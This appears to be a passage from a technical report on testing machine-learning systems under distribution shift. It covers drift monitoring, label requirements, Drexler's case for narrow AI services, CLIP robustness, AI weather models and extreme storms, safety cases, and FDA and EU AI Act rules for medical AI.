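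Drift tests can also miss changes that reduce accuracy. Recht and colleagues' networks could barely distinguish the old CIFAR-10 test images from the new ones, yet typical models were 8 points less accurate on the new images. Leest and colleagues cite earlier work that found only a weak correlation between drift measures and performance loss.

Even a large change in the inputs can have different effects depending on its cause. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls because people are listening less, more of them will probably leave. But recorded listening also falls if the software fails to match users to their listening records and fills in zeros. These users are as likely to stay as before, but the model has the wrong information about them.

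Reweighting the old labelled data to match the new inputs works for the real change in behaviour, estimating the model's F1 score with an average error of 0.01. For the software fault, the error was 0.16, because reweighting treats users with false zeros like people who had really stopped listening. A method that treats every change as a recording fault had an error of 0.05 for the software fault but 0.41 for the behaviour change.

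Leest and colleagues reproduce both kinds of change on old data with known answers. If a fault has erased the ages of 60% of current users, they erase ages at the same rate in the old data and fill the gaps as the live software does. They then reweight the old users to match the current population, using only information that the fault hasn't affected. Running the model on the result gives an estimate of its current performance. With missing-data faults, the average errors in estimated accuracy, in points, were:

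| Data | Assume no change | Reweighting alone | Fault and population together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve public datasets | 3.38 | 2.55 | 1.70 |
| Streaming subscribers | 13.45 | 4.87 | 2.95 |
| Loan defaults | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.46 |

The combined method usually did best, but assuming no change gave a smaller error for the F1 score on loan defaults. The researchers also created the faults themselves and told the method which ones were present. In practice, finding the fault is much of the work.

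The same technique can estimate which repair is worth making. In one simulated week of the streaming example, a failure that affected a substantial share of users was hardly worth repairing, while correcting a payment code would have helped more. In another week, the method did not detect a sharp fall in the model's performance. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before, and the monitored data did not capture the effect on the model.

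### Answering only the confident cases

A system can also limit its errors by declining to answer uncertain cases, which is called *selective prediction*. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with a certificate, a statistical guarantee that at least a set share of the answers they give are right. The guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied the labelled cases behind it, so the paper tests what happens when that distribution changes.

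They used requests to a virtual assistant, some of which were outside anything it could do. The target was 90% correct among the requests it answered. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the traffic, only 75.3% of answers were right under the old certificate. This is a label shift, and reweighting can repair it:

| Response to the shift | Answers that were right | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
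| Reweighting with the true proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweighting with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |

The assistant met its target with the true proportions but declined more than half of the requests. A real operator would have only estimated proportions, and with those the assistant answered more requests but missed the target.

Priye and colleagues then turned some confident right answers into wrong ones without changing the inputs. Every importance weight was therefore 1, so reweighting could not correct for the change, and only fresh labels helped. After a 5% change, a new certificate based on fresh labels brought the share of right answers to 91.3%, but the assistant answered only 51.7% of requests. After a 10% change, the procedure could not certify anything, and the assistant declined every request.

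Another test used a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time. It had only an 11.3% chance of detecting a 2.5% change within 2,000 labels. Collecting that many labels takes about 40,000 requests, so the assistant could have given up to 1,000 extra wrong answers, probably without the monitor detecting the change.

### How many fresh labels it takes

Suppose the monitor pools its labels and divides a 5% false-alarm rate equally among its 80 checks. By rough extrapolation, raising the chance of detection from 11% to 80% would then have taken about four times as many labels, or 8,000. At a 5% labelling rate, collecting them would have taken about 160,000 requests.

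A single planned audit is cheaper because it has only one chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose a model's accuracy was 90%, and the team labels a random sample of current cases to see whether it has fallen. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an 80% chance of detecting the fall takes roughly this many labels:

| Fall in accuracy | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 |
| 5 points | 250 |
| 2.5 points | 950 |
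| 1 point | 5,700 |

The repeated checks explain only part of the difference between 950 and 8,000. The audit calculation also treats the old accuracy as known exactly, and a 2.5% change in the assistant's confident answers may have lowered its accuracy by less than 2.5 points.

Certifying a selective system also takes more labels as its error rate approaches the limit. Priye and colleagues calculate that, with a limit of 10%, a system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 labelled cases among those it answers to have an 80% chance of being certified. Certifying 50 groups separately takes 450 per group, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, each group needs 13,407, or about 670,000 in total.

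Monitoring sensitivity also takes many labels, because it is measured only on ill patients, who may be rare. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 250 ill patients. If 2% of patients are ill, that requires a random sample of about 12,500 people. Checking only the patients whom the model flagged would take far fewer labels, but it would not reveal the ill patients whom the model missed. A hospital can reduce the number of labels it needs by sampling more heavily among unflagged patients with fairly high scores and then reweighting the results, as long as it also checks some with low scores.

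A hospital can get X-rays labelled faster by paying radiologists to read them again, but spending more doesn't help when the label depends on an outcome that hasn't happened yet. In the streaming example, labels take 37 days to arrive, so even a team that tracked every subscriber would learn about a fault more than five weeks late.

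## Does a narrow task make a system easier to vouch for?

Checking a deployed system takes newly labeled data, and the wider the range of cases the system handles, the more labels a tester needs. One response is to keep systems narrow, since a program that only grades retinal photographs leaves less to check than one that answers any medical question. Yet most of the failures in earlier sections occurred in narrow systems, such as pneumonia detectors and sepsis alerts.

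### The argument from bounded tasks

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, such as translation or engineering design, instead of one general agent. His main concern is keeping very capable systems under control, and he makes his points about testing in several different places. Put together, they run roughly like this:

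1. Each service has a bounded task, such as turning a text in one language into a text in another, so developers can tell good results from bad ones.
2. Each released version can be a fixed piece of software that has stopped learning, so users get the version that developers tested.
3. Abilities far from the task are absent. A vision system can't prove theorems, so nobody has to test what it would do with that ability.
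4. Developers can therefore test each service thoroughly before release, compare it with rivals and have independent reviewers look for faults.
5. They can also build larger systems out of well-tested parts, and reuse those parts for new purposes.

A narrow task makes a system easier to vouch for only if the test cases resemble the cases in use. A translator that passes a thorough test on news articles may still do badly on text messages, although the task is the same. Freezing the software doesn't help if the inputs change. Knowing that a vision system can't do other tasks doesn't help us predict how well it will see in fog.

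This assumption is most likely to fail when developers reuse a system. For example, a developer might take a translator tested on written text and feed it the output of a speech recognizer, which has misheard words and no punctuation. The translator's test score doesn't measure its accuracy on such text. Errors also accumulate across connected parts, even when each part's inputs resemble its test data. Suppose five parts run in sequence, each is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. If any error spoils the result, the whole system is right only about 90% of the time.

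Drexler points out that nobody needs a formal definition of translation, because the training data and objective define it implicitly. But any fault in the data then becomes part of the definition. Epic's first sepsis model also had a narrow task, but its labels came from billing codes, so the task became predicting sepsis that doctors had already recognized.

Besides testing before release, Drexler expects developers to pool experience from every copy in use and to release upgrades. With thousands of copies running, a rare fault should soon appear in one of them. This works well when users can see the mistake, as with a nonsensical translation, but a missed tumour may go unnoticed for years. Comparing rival services helps less if they trained on similar data, because they may share a shortcut and agree on the wrong answer.

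### Task, training data and conditions of use

Arguments about narrow systems often run together three things that can vary separately. A *narrow task* is a single job, such as grading retinal photographs. A *narrow training distribution* comes from few sources or covers few kinds of input. *Narrow conditions of use* limit what the system will meet once it is running, for instance by allowing only one type of camera. Four systems from this argument and from earlier sections show the difference:

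| System | Task | Training data | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general translation service | Narrow | Broad: text on every subject | Broad: whatever users type |
| Google's eye screening in Tamil Nadu | Narrow | Fairly broad: American and Indian photographs | Narrow: three camera models, eye drops when needed |
| The Singapore eye-screening system in a house-to-house survey | Narrow | Narrower: hospital photographs | Unlike the training data: handheld cameras, no eye drops |
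| Epic's sepsis model, version 1 | Narrow | Narrow: three health systems | Broad: hundreds of hospitals |

All four have a narrow task, so a narrow task can't explain why the Tamil Nadu programme continued to perform well while the Singapore system and the sepsis model did poorly.

Drexler separates a system's task from its training data. He uses translation to show that a system with a tightly bounded job can still benefit from very broad knowledge, since a good translator has to know something about sport, chemistry and history. His position is therefore compatible with training every service on as much varied data as possible. He also mentions narrow conditions of use in passing, noting that self-driving software controls particular cars, usually on particular streets.

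The case against narrow systems is a case against narrow training data. Narrow data can leave a shortcut intact. In Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons example, a second source with a different layout would have broken the link between position and shape. Narrow data also leave the model's behaviour on other inputs undetermined. Drexler argues that information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from the system, which he finds reassuring because it limits what the system can do. But the same premise implies that a model trained without handheld photographs may lack something it needs to read them.

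Narrow conditions of use help a tester most directly, because they reduce the number of situations to check. Suppose a clinic uses three camera models, with or without eye drops, on patients in four age groups. That makes 24 combinations. If the clinic tests 400 labelled photographs of each, enough to measure accuracy to within about five percentage points, it needs 9,600 in total. If it accepted photographs from 30 camera models, it would need 96,000, even though the task would be the same.

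### Does broad training data explain CLIP?

To find out whether breadth of data helps, researchers have compared models by *effective robustness*, their accuracy on shifted data above the usual line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique meant to make them more robust. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, meaning new photographs instead of artificially altered ones. The gains were small, and some models got none:

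| Additional training data | Effective robustness, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures from 11,000 classes instead of 1,000 | 2.1 |
| One billion Instagram pictures | 1.5 |
| 300 million pictures collected by Google, EfficientNet-L2 model | 1.1 |
| The same 300 million pictures, ResNet-101 model | −0.2 |

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set, but OpenAI's later CLIP models lost only 6. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so we can't tell from this result which difference mattered. It learned from 400 million web pictures with captions instead of class labels, by matching each picture to its own caption among many others. It also classifies new pictures by comparing them with written descriptions of the classes.

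Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They ruled out the amount of data because training on a random part of a dataset only moves a model along the line. To test the captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one network on these pictures and captions using CLIP's method, and a matching network on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. The network trained with captions was no more robust than the one trained with labels.

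Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, starting with 15 million captioned pictures from another Flickr collection. They trained a network on the pictures alone, then turned the captions into class labels by searching them for the names of ImageNet classes. This network used no language model but was about as accurate as a network trained like CLIP. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more varied pictures. On this account, captions help only indirectly, by letting developers use pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

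The experiment with matched pictures is well controlled but small. CLIP trained on more than 800 times as many pictures, and the best of the small captioned models got only 31.5% of ImageNet test pictures right. Captions could still matter at a larger scale. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), a later study that discusses this work, still calls the source of CLIP's robustness an open question. Taori and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because two models that used the same 300 million pictures ended up on opposite sides of the line. The two models also differed in design and training method, but they show that adding pictures isn't enough on its own to make a model robust.

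### What fine-tuning takes away

A developer who wants a narrow product and broad training can start with a model like CLIP and fine-tune it for one task, but fine-tuning seems to remove some of the benefit of the broad training. Andreassen and colleagues, cited by Fang and colleagues, found that effective robustness falls almost continuously as fine-tuning proceeds.

This doesn't always make the model less accurate in deployment. The line from an earlier section predicts 72.2% accuracy on shifted data for a model with 80% on the ordinary test, and 81.5% for a model with 90%. Suppose a broad model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 79% on shifted data, and fine-tuning raises those scores to 90% and 82%. Its effective robustness has dropped from 6.8 points to half a point, but it is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data. The ten-point gain on the ordinary test could lead people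 to expect a much larger improvement than users will get.

Fine-tuning can also make a model perform worse. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset by how unfamiliar its pictures and class names were compared with ImageNet's. The more unfamiliar the dataset, the worse the fine-tuned model did compared with the original, with a correlation of −0.76.

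The class names account for much of that pattern. A dataset's unfamiliarity had a correlation of −0.61 with the result when scored by class names alone, but only −0.10 when scored by pictures alone. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have hurt mainly when the model had to recognize new kinds of object. That matters more when developers reuse a fine-tuned part for a new purpose, as Drexler proposes, than when a product looks for the same disease at every hospital.

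### Storms withheld from training

The most direct test of narrow training data comes from weather forecasting. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, changed only the training data and kept the task and the test storms the same. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the records. To imitate one, the researchers removed the strongest storms from the training data and checked whether a model could still forecast storms that strong.

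The researchers used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and feeds each prediction back in to forecast further. They trained it on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. For one training set, they removed every moment at which pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and nearly all storms in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the scale. They trained each version of the network five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

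| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms removed everywhere | Far too weak, with pressure barely below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from one ocean basin | In that basin, much better than with none anywhere, though usually not as good as with everything |

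Losing a quarter of the data did no harm by itself, so the failure came from which data were missing. The network trained without strong storms could forecast that a storm would start to strengthen, but its forecasts levelled off soon after they passed the highest intensity in its training data. When the researchers started it with a storm already beyond that intensity, it predicted that the storm would weaken. All of its forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 missed the storm's rise to Category 5, and nothing in them indicated a problem.

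An ordinary test wouldn't have indicated one either. The network trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather, on the tropics as a whole and on weaker storms. It also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well, because the large-scale winds that steer a storm are not unusual.

A network trained without any strong storms from the western Pacific could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in other oceans. On 3 of the 13 storms tested, it did about as well as the network trained on everything. This transfer between oceans surprised the researchers, because the network's inputs indirectly reveal the location. The training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help, since they draw their energy from temperature contrasts instead of the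 heat released by condensing water.

This suggests asking, before vouching for a system, whether its training data include cases that work the same way as those in deployment, even if they come from other places. A model trained on images of the same disease from similar equipment elsewhere may work well at a hospital in a new country. Training on thousands of X-rays that only look similar may help much less.

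The experiment was a severe test because it left a wide gap between the strongest training storms and the test storms, whereas a real record-breaking storm might be only slightly stronger than earlier ones. The experiment also tested only FourCastNet, which needed little enough compute to train 25 times. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way, but they haven't shown it.

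*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer AI models with a leading physics-based forecasting system. On 41 storms from 2025, the best AI model predicted the location more accurately than the physics-based system in about 90% of cases. But the AI models still tended to underestimate peak winds, even after two of them had been fine-tuned on data with stronger winds. Their predicted storm strengths stayed close to those in the original training data, which are known to understate storm strength. The study didn't withhold strong storms from training, so it doesn't show whether these models could forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data.

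### Limits of breadth

Broad training data may help partly because fewer test inputs are new to the model. CLIP's web pictures probably include sketches, cartoons and paintings, so a test on sketches that is out-of-distribution for an ImageNet model may not be for CLIP. Son and colleagues cite work in which CLIP models retrained on cleaner data did worse on such tests. If that is why CLIP scores well on sketches, the score is still useful to someone who needs to classify sketches, but it is poor evidence about pictures that are rare on the web, such as images from a new hospital scanner.

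Son and colleagues tried to imitate unfamiliar pictures by making CLIP forget some familiar ones. They continued its training on ordinary captioned pictures while also training it to treat a collection of sketches, clip art and other styles as indistinguishable from random noise. The resulting model's accuracy was 45.5% on the sketches and 53.0% on the clip art, compared with 57.2% and 67.0% for a model that had only the ordinary training. Its accuracy on ImageNet was only 3.2 points lower, so general damage to the model explains just part of the loss. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of unfamiliarity, because a model that had never seen a sketch wouldn't have learned to treat sketches as noise.

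General-purpose models can also be inconsistent on easy questions, which a single test score can hide. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of these models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 86% of the groups.

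That is better than it may look, because a model that was right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 16 answers right for only 61% of the groups. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain questions. Across the benchmark, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which is the kind of weakness a tester can look for. The benchmark includes only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, so the failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general. People were right 91% of the time on the original version of each question, but they weren't asked the same question 16 times.

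A general model's average score over many tasks is poor evidence that it will do well on one of them. A company that wants to use such a model to read gauges in photographs should test it on photographs of gauges, with repeated tries and small changes to the wording of the prompt. A conventional image classifier is simpler to test because it usually gives the same answer for the same image, though a slightly different image can still change its answer.

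### Choosing between a specialist and a general model

A specialized model has the advantage when developers can train it on data from the place where it will be used. In Dong and colleagues' video task, a model trained and tested on the same source did far better than any method trained only on other sources. The same reasoning applies to local tuning of Epic's second sepsis model. But the advantage may disappear when the inputs change, and a second site may need its own data and test.

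A broader model is the better choice when inputs will vary in ways the developer can't list in advance, provided its training covered something similar. But pretraining on broad data doesn't guarantee a smaller drop in performance. On new topics, Verma's pretrained language model lost more average precision than a simple word-based classifier. Miller and colleagues' satellite-image models followed the same linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy with or without ImageNet pretraining. None of these experiments compared a finished medical product with a current general-purpose model at a new hospital, so they don't show which a hospital should buy.

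The choice also affects whether a test stays valid. Drexler's argument depends on users getting the version that developers tested, but they may get a different one when a supplier runs the model on its own computers. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results because Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to a successor. A hospital can avoid this by installing a fixed copy of either a specialist program or a general model with downloadable weights. It can also limit either kind to images from the scanners it has tested and send the rest to a radiologist.

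## What an assurance claim can rest on

An *assurance claim* is a statement, backed by evidence, that a system will perform acceptably under stated conditions of use. "97% accurate" is not one yet, because it leaves out the conditions. Brant and colleagues' audit of Google's eye-screening software in Tamil Nadu supplies most of what a complete version needs:

| Part of the claim | Eye screening in Tamil Nadu |
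|---|---|
| Metric | Sensitivity 97.0%, specificity 96.4% |
| Threshold | Severe or proliferative retinopathy |
| Population | 4,537 people screened at 45 sites |
| Period | 2019 to 2023 |
| Equipment | Three camera models, with eye drops when needed |
| Cases left out | Photographs that the software rejected (20.9%) or on which the specialists reached no consensus |
| Worst-served group | People over 60, who had about a third of their photographs rejected |

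Shortening all this to "97% accurate" would make the claim almost worthless, because only about 3% of the people in the audit had severe or proliferative retinopathy, so a program that cleared everyone would also be about 97% accurate. The threshold matters just as much, since Epic's second sepsis model needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 to reach the same sensitivity at four health systems.

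*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, adds the system's version, the acceptable level of risk, and the changes that should trigger a new test. The version belongs in the claim because retraining can change a model's behaviour. Listing the triggers in advance helps users see when they need new evidence, such as when a clinic buys a camera model that the claim doesn't cover.

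### Rare failures

Some claims are about failures that should almost never happen. If a system fails on a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails in 1 of every 10,000 cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 30,000 independent cases is just under 5%. A tester who checks 30,000 field cases and finds no failures can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after n cases with no failures is 3/n at the same confidence.

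That claim covers only the source that supplied the cases. If the cases came from many clinics, it covers the average failure rate across those clinics, weighted by how many cases each supplied. For a clinic that supplied 300 of the 30,000, there is evidence only that its own rate is below about 1%. The cases must also be independent, and the checks must catch the failures. If the checks catch only half of them, the same clean record supports a limit of 2 in 10,000.

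Such a test is also hard to pass. A system whose true failure rate is one in 20,000 cases, half the claimed limit, still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. After one failure, the tester needs about 47,000 cases in total to make the same claim. The tester should decide the rule for extending the test before it begins.

### Conditions that nobody tested

Suppose a test shows 97% accuracy under conditions that make up 95% of actual use, and nobody knows anything about the other 5%. If a is the accuracy in the untested conditions, then:

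overall accuracy = 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × a

Since a can be anything from 0 to 1, overall accuracy lies between 92.15% and 97.15%. If the tested conditions made up only 80% of use, the range would be 77.6% to 97.6%.

Untested conditions weaken claims about rare failures far more than claims about average accuracy. Suppose a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases across the tested 95% of use. If it fails in every case in the other 5%, its overall failure rate is about 5%, roughly 500 times as high. To claim 1 in 10,000 overall, the developers must either make untested conditions rarer than that or have the system recognize them and pass those cases to a person. Narrow conditions of use help more here than the narrow tasks in Drexler's argument.

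*CUBICS* (2026) proposes dividing a system's operating conditions into situations, such as combinations of weather and lighting, and estimating performance in each one. Results from the field then update the estimates, so developers can see which situations still have little evidence. But such a record covers only the differences that somebody chose to list. For example, a table arranged by patients' age and sex would not have shown that the fourth Camelyon17 hospital stained its tissue differently.

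### Linking the claim to its evidence

Engineers in fields such as aviation set out their reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, adapt this to machine learning. Their method, developed at the University of York, has six stages:

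| Stage | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements depend on the model, and in what environment |
| 2. Requirements | That measurable targets for the model capture those requirements |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
| 4. Learning | That the chosen model meets the targets on the developers' own test data |
| 5. Verification | That it also meets them on data hidden from the developers |
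| 6. Deployment | That the whole system is safe with the model in it, and stays safe in use |

For example, a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing must identify people on or near the crossing from 50 metres away. The team turns this requirement into targets for the model, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 across a defined range of lighting. The training pictures must cover that range. A separate verification team looks for realistic situations that might make the model fail, such as fog, rain and ice together. Once the car is on the road, a sensor measures the light, and the car hands control back to the driver if it gets too dark.

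*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency braking system for pedestrians and reports that following it produces 34 pieces of evidence. That is a lot of documentation for one component, but it forces a team to write down assumptions that a test score leaves out, so a reviewer can challenge them.

### Where the argument can fail

Distribution shift first threatens the assurance argument at the data stage. Hawkins and colleagues describe a British medical system built on data from American hospitals. The team must explain how patients, policies and equipment differ between the two countries and how those differences affect the data's validity. The team can list the differences without labelled British cases, but it needs such cases to measure the effect on accuracy. A well-written justification could easily hide the lack of that measurement.

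The labels can also be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues cite a retinal model whose measured errors fell by 30%, with no change to the model, when the three specialists who had labelled the images settled their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.

Teams usually can't collect complete data. In another example from Hawkins and colleagues, a model must recognize 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 5% for each combination takes at least 59 pictures without a mistake, or about a million in all, and 5% is a poor standard for road signs. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most teams can't cover every combination and ask them to explain why the remaining gaps are acceptable. That explanation is a judgment, which limits how strong the assurance claim can be.

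Verifying a model on data hidden from its developers protects against overfitting, which the ImageNet and Kaggle studies found to be the smaller problem, but it doesn't protect against shift if the hidden data come from the same hospital as the training data. Hawkins and colleagues mention using data from different hospitals as one way to make verification more independent, and they want more independence for more critical systems. Verification on data from different hospitals should probably be the minimum for a product that will be sold to new hospitals.

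Underspecification complicates the choice of model. Hawkins and colleagues describe a team with five models that all meet the minimum accuracy for every class of object, each doing better than the others on a different class, and treat the choice among them as a trade-off between classes. But D'Amour and colleagues' experiments show that such models can also differ in ways that none of the listed targets measure. The robustness targets act as stress tests and will reveal some of these differences. A careful record of the training won't reveal the rest, because identical training can produce all five models.

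The last weak point is operation. A light sensor works well because darkness is easy to measure. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest statistical checks that inputs stay close to the training data, but input monitoring can miss harmful changes. They require teams to show that the model still performs acceptably in use, but leave some of the advice on how to do this to separate guidance.

A failed assumption may invalidate only part of a safety case. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes linking every claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that engineers can see which claims a change affects. For example, a shift in the data may leave a system safe but invalidate the calibration used to set an alarm threshold. The team would then recheck the threshold and keep the rest of the safety case.

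The links also discourage teams from combining evidence that doesn't belong together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling results that hold under different conditions, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls for field data that is recent and traceable to a particular version. Suppose a vendor has 20,000 failure-free cases from an old version at one hospital and 10,000 from a new version at another. The total is 30,000, but neither version has enough cases to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at either hospital.

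### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has addressed these problems in several documents, most of them unfinished. The broadest, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025), is draft guidance from January 2025 on managing a device from design through use. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the guidance is 67 pages long, covers topics such as risk, data and user interfaces, and gives examples of what to submit to the agency.

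The FDA put the final version of its AI guidance on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. According to MedTech Dive, developers must train their algorithms on data that reflect the intended population. That is sensible, but a vendor could comply without testing the scanners a particular buyer owns.

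The FDA first issued final guidance on planned changes in December 2024, according to RAPS (2024), an association for regulatory professionals. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. A manufacturer describes in advance how it will modify a device, how it will develop and validate each modification, and what the effects will be. The FDA reviews this plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. If the manufacturer validates a retrained model only by repeating the original held-out test, the model could pass and still do worse at some hospitals.

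The FDA has so far mainly asked questions about how devices perform after sale. *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (FDA, 2025) states that retrospective tests and static benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asks manufacturers and hospitals how they detect a decline in performance and what prompts them to investigate. Comments closed on December 1, 2025, and the document sets no policy. A discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, August 2026) also asks about monitoring. The FDA's finished guidance covers changes that manufacturers make to a model, but its advice on changes in patients and hospitals is still either a draft or a list of questions.

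The European Union's AI Act goes further by setting binding requirements for *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data after sale. The Act sets no required accuracy percentage, which is reasonable for a law that covers both exam marking and cancer detection, but this leaves the difficult decision of what level is appropriate to standards and guidance.

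These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by a Slovenian regulator. The National Law Review lists hiring and credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second. So a European hospital that buys an X-ray classifier in 2027 will have to ask for this evidence itself. The European Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring after sale, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

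*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a separate standard for researchers publishing studies of clinical prediction models, whether the models use traditional statistics or machine learning. Its checklist includes where and when the data were collected, who the patients were, and how the model performed in important subgroups, with margins of error. Readers could fill in most of the table at the start of this section from a study that follows it. But the standard only covers reporting, so a study can satisfy every item and still describe a test at the wrong hospital.

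### Testing at each hospital

A product can meet all these requirements and still do badly at a particular hospital. The direct remedy is *local validation*, in which each hospital tests the product on its own patients before using it. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* reports growing calls for this, because good results at one outside hospital don't guarantee good results at the next. A local test also lets a hospital set its own alarm threshold.

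*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends testing a model first on the hospital's past records, then running it silently, so that it scores current patients but staff don't see the results. Silent running can expose problems that don't show up in old records, such as a blood test result that reaches the software too late to be useful. The amount of testing should match the intended use. A hospital that builds a tool for itself doesn't have to show that it works elsewhere, but a company selling to hundreds of hospitals does.

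The main objection is the time and labelling required, which are hardest on small hospitals. A small hospital needs as many labelled cases as a large one to get the same margin of error. Suppose a model is meant to find 90% of patients with a disease that affects 2% of admissions. Measuring its sensitivity to within six percentage points takes about 100 ill patients, or 5,000 admissions. A hospital with 50,000 admissions a year sees that many in five weeks, but one with 2,500 needs two years. The smaller hospital could use old records instead of waiting, but two years of records may include patients from before a change of equipment or treatment.

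A shared testing service could reduce the cost. Small hospitals could share statisticians, software and the specialists who label cases, and none of them would have to design its own test. But results from one hospital's patients may not apply to another's. If the service tests a product on one central dataset, the result is another external validation, and each hospital still has to guess whether its patients resemble those in the dataset. Pooling cases from ten similar clinics gives a precise average for the ten, but may hide a failure at one of them. It would probably be most useful for central experts to test the product on a small sample from each clinic and report the results separately.

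The other objection to local testing is that its results go out of date. *Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* calls any validation a "snapshot", and *From bedside to bench* argues that no tool can count as fully validated, because patients and care keep changing. This is a good argument against treating one local test as permanent approval, but not against local testing, since a result from another hospital goes out of date just as fast. The usual answer is to repeat the test on a schedule and after any change that the claim lists as a trigger. Detecting a five-point fall from 90% accuracy takes about 250 labels, so a quarterly check would take about 1,000 a year. A large radiology department could manage that, but it would be a serious burden for a rural clinic.

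Repeated tests become harder to interpret once staff use the model. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the illness never develops, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. This affects models that predict future events, such as sepsis. It matters less for a model that grades photographs, because a specialist can grade the same photograph later without seeing the model's answer.

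Local tests can also miss a shortcut that works at most hospitals, such as relying on chest tubes. And 400 local cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.75%. For claims about rarer failures, a hospital still depends on the vendor's larger tests and on reasons to think those tests apply to its patients.
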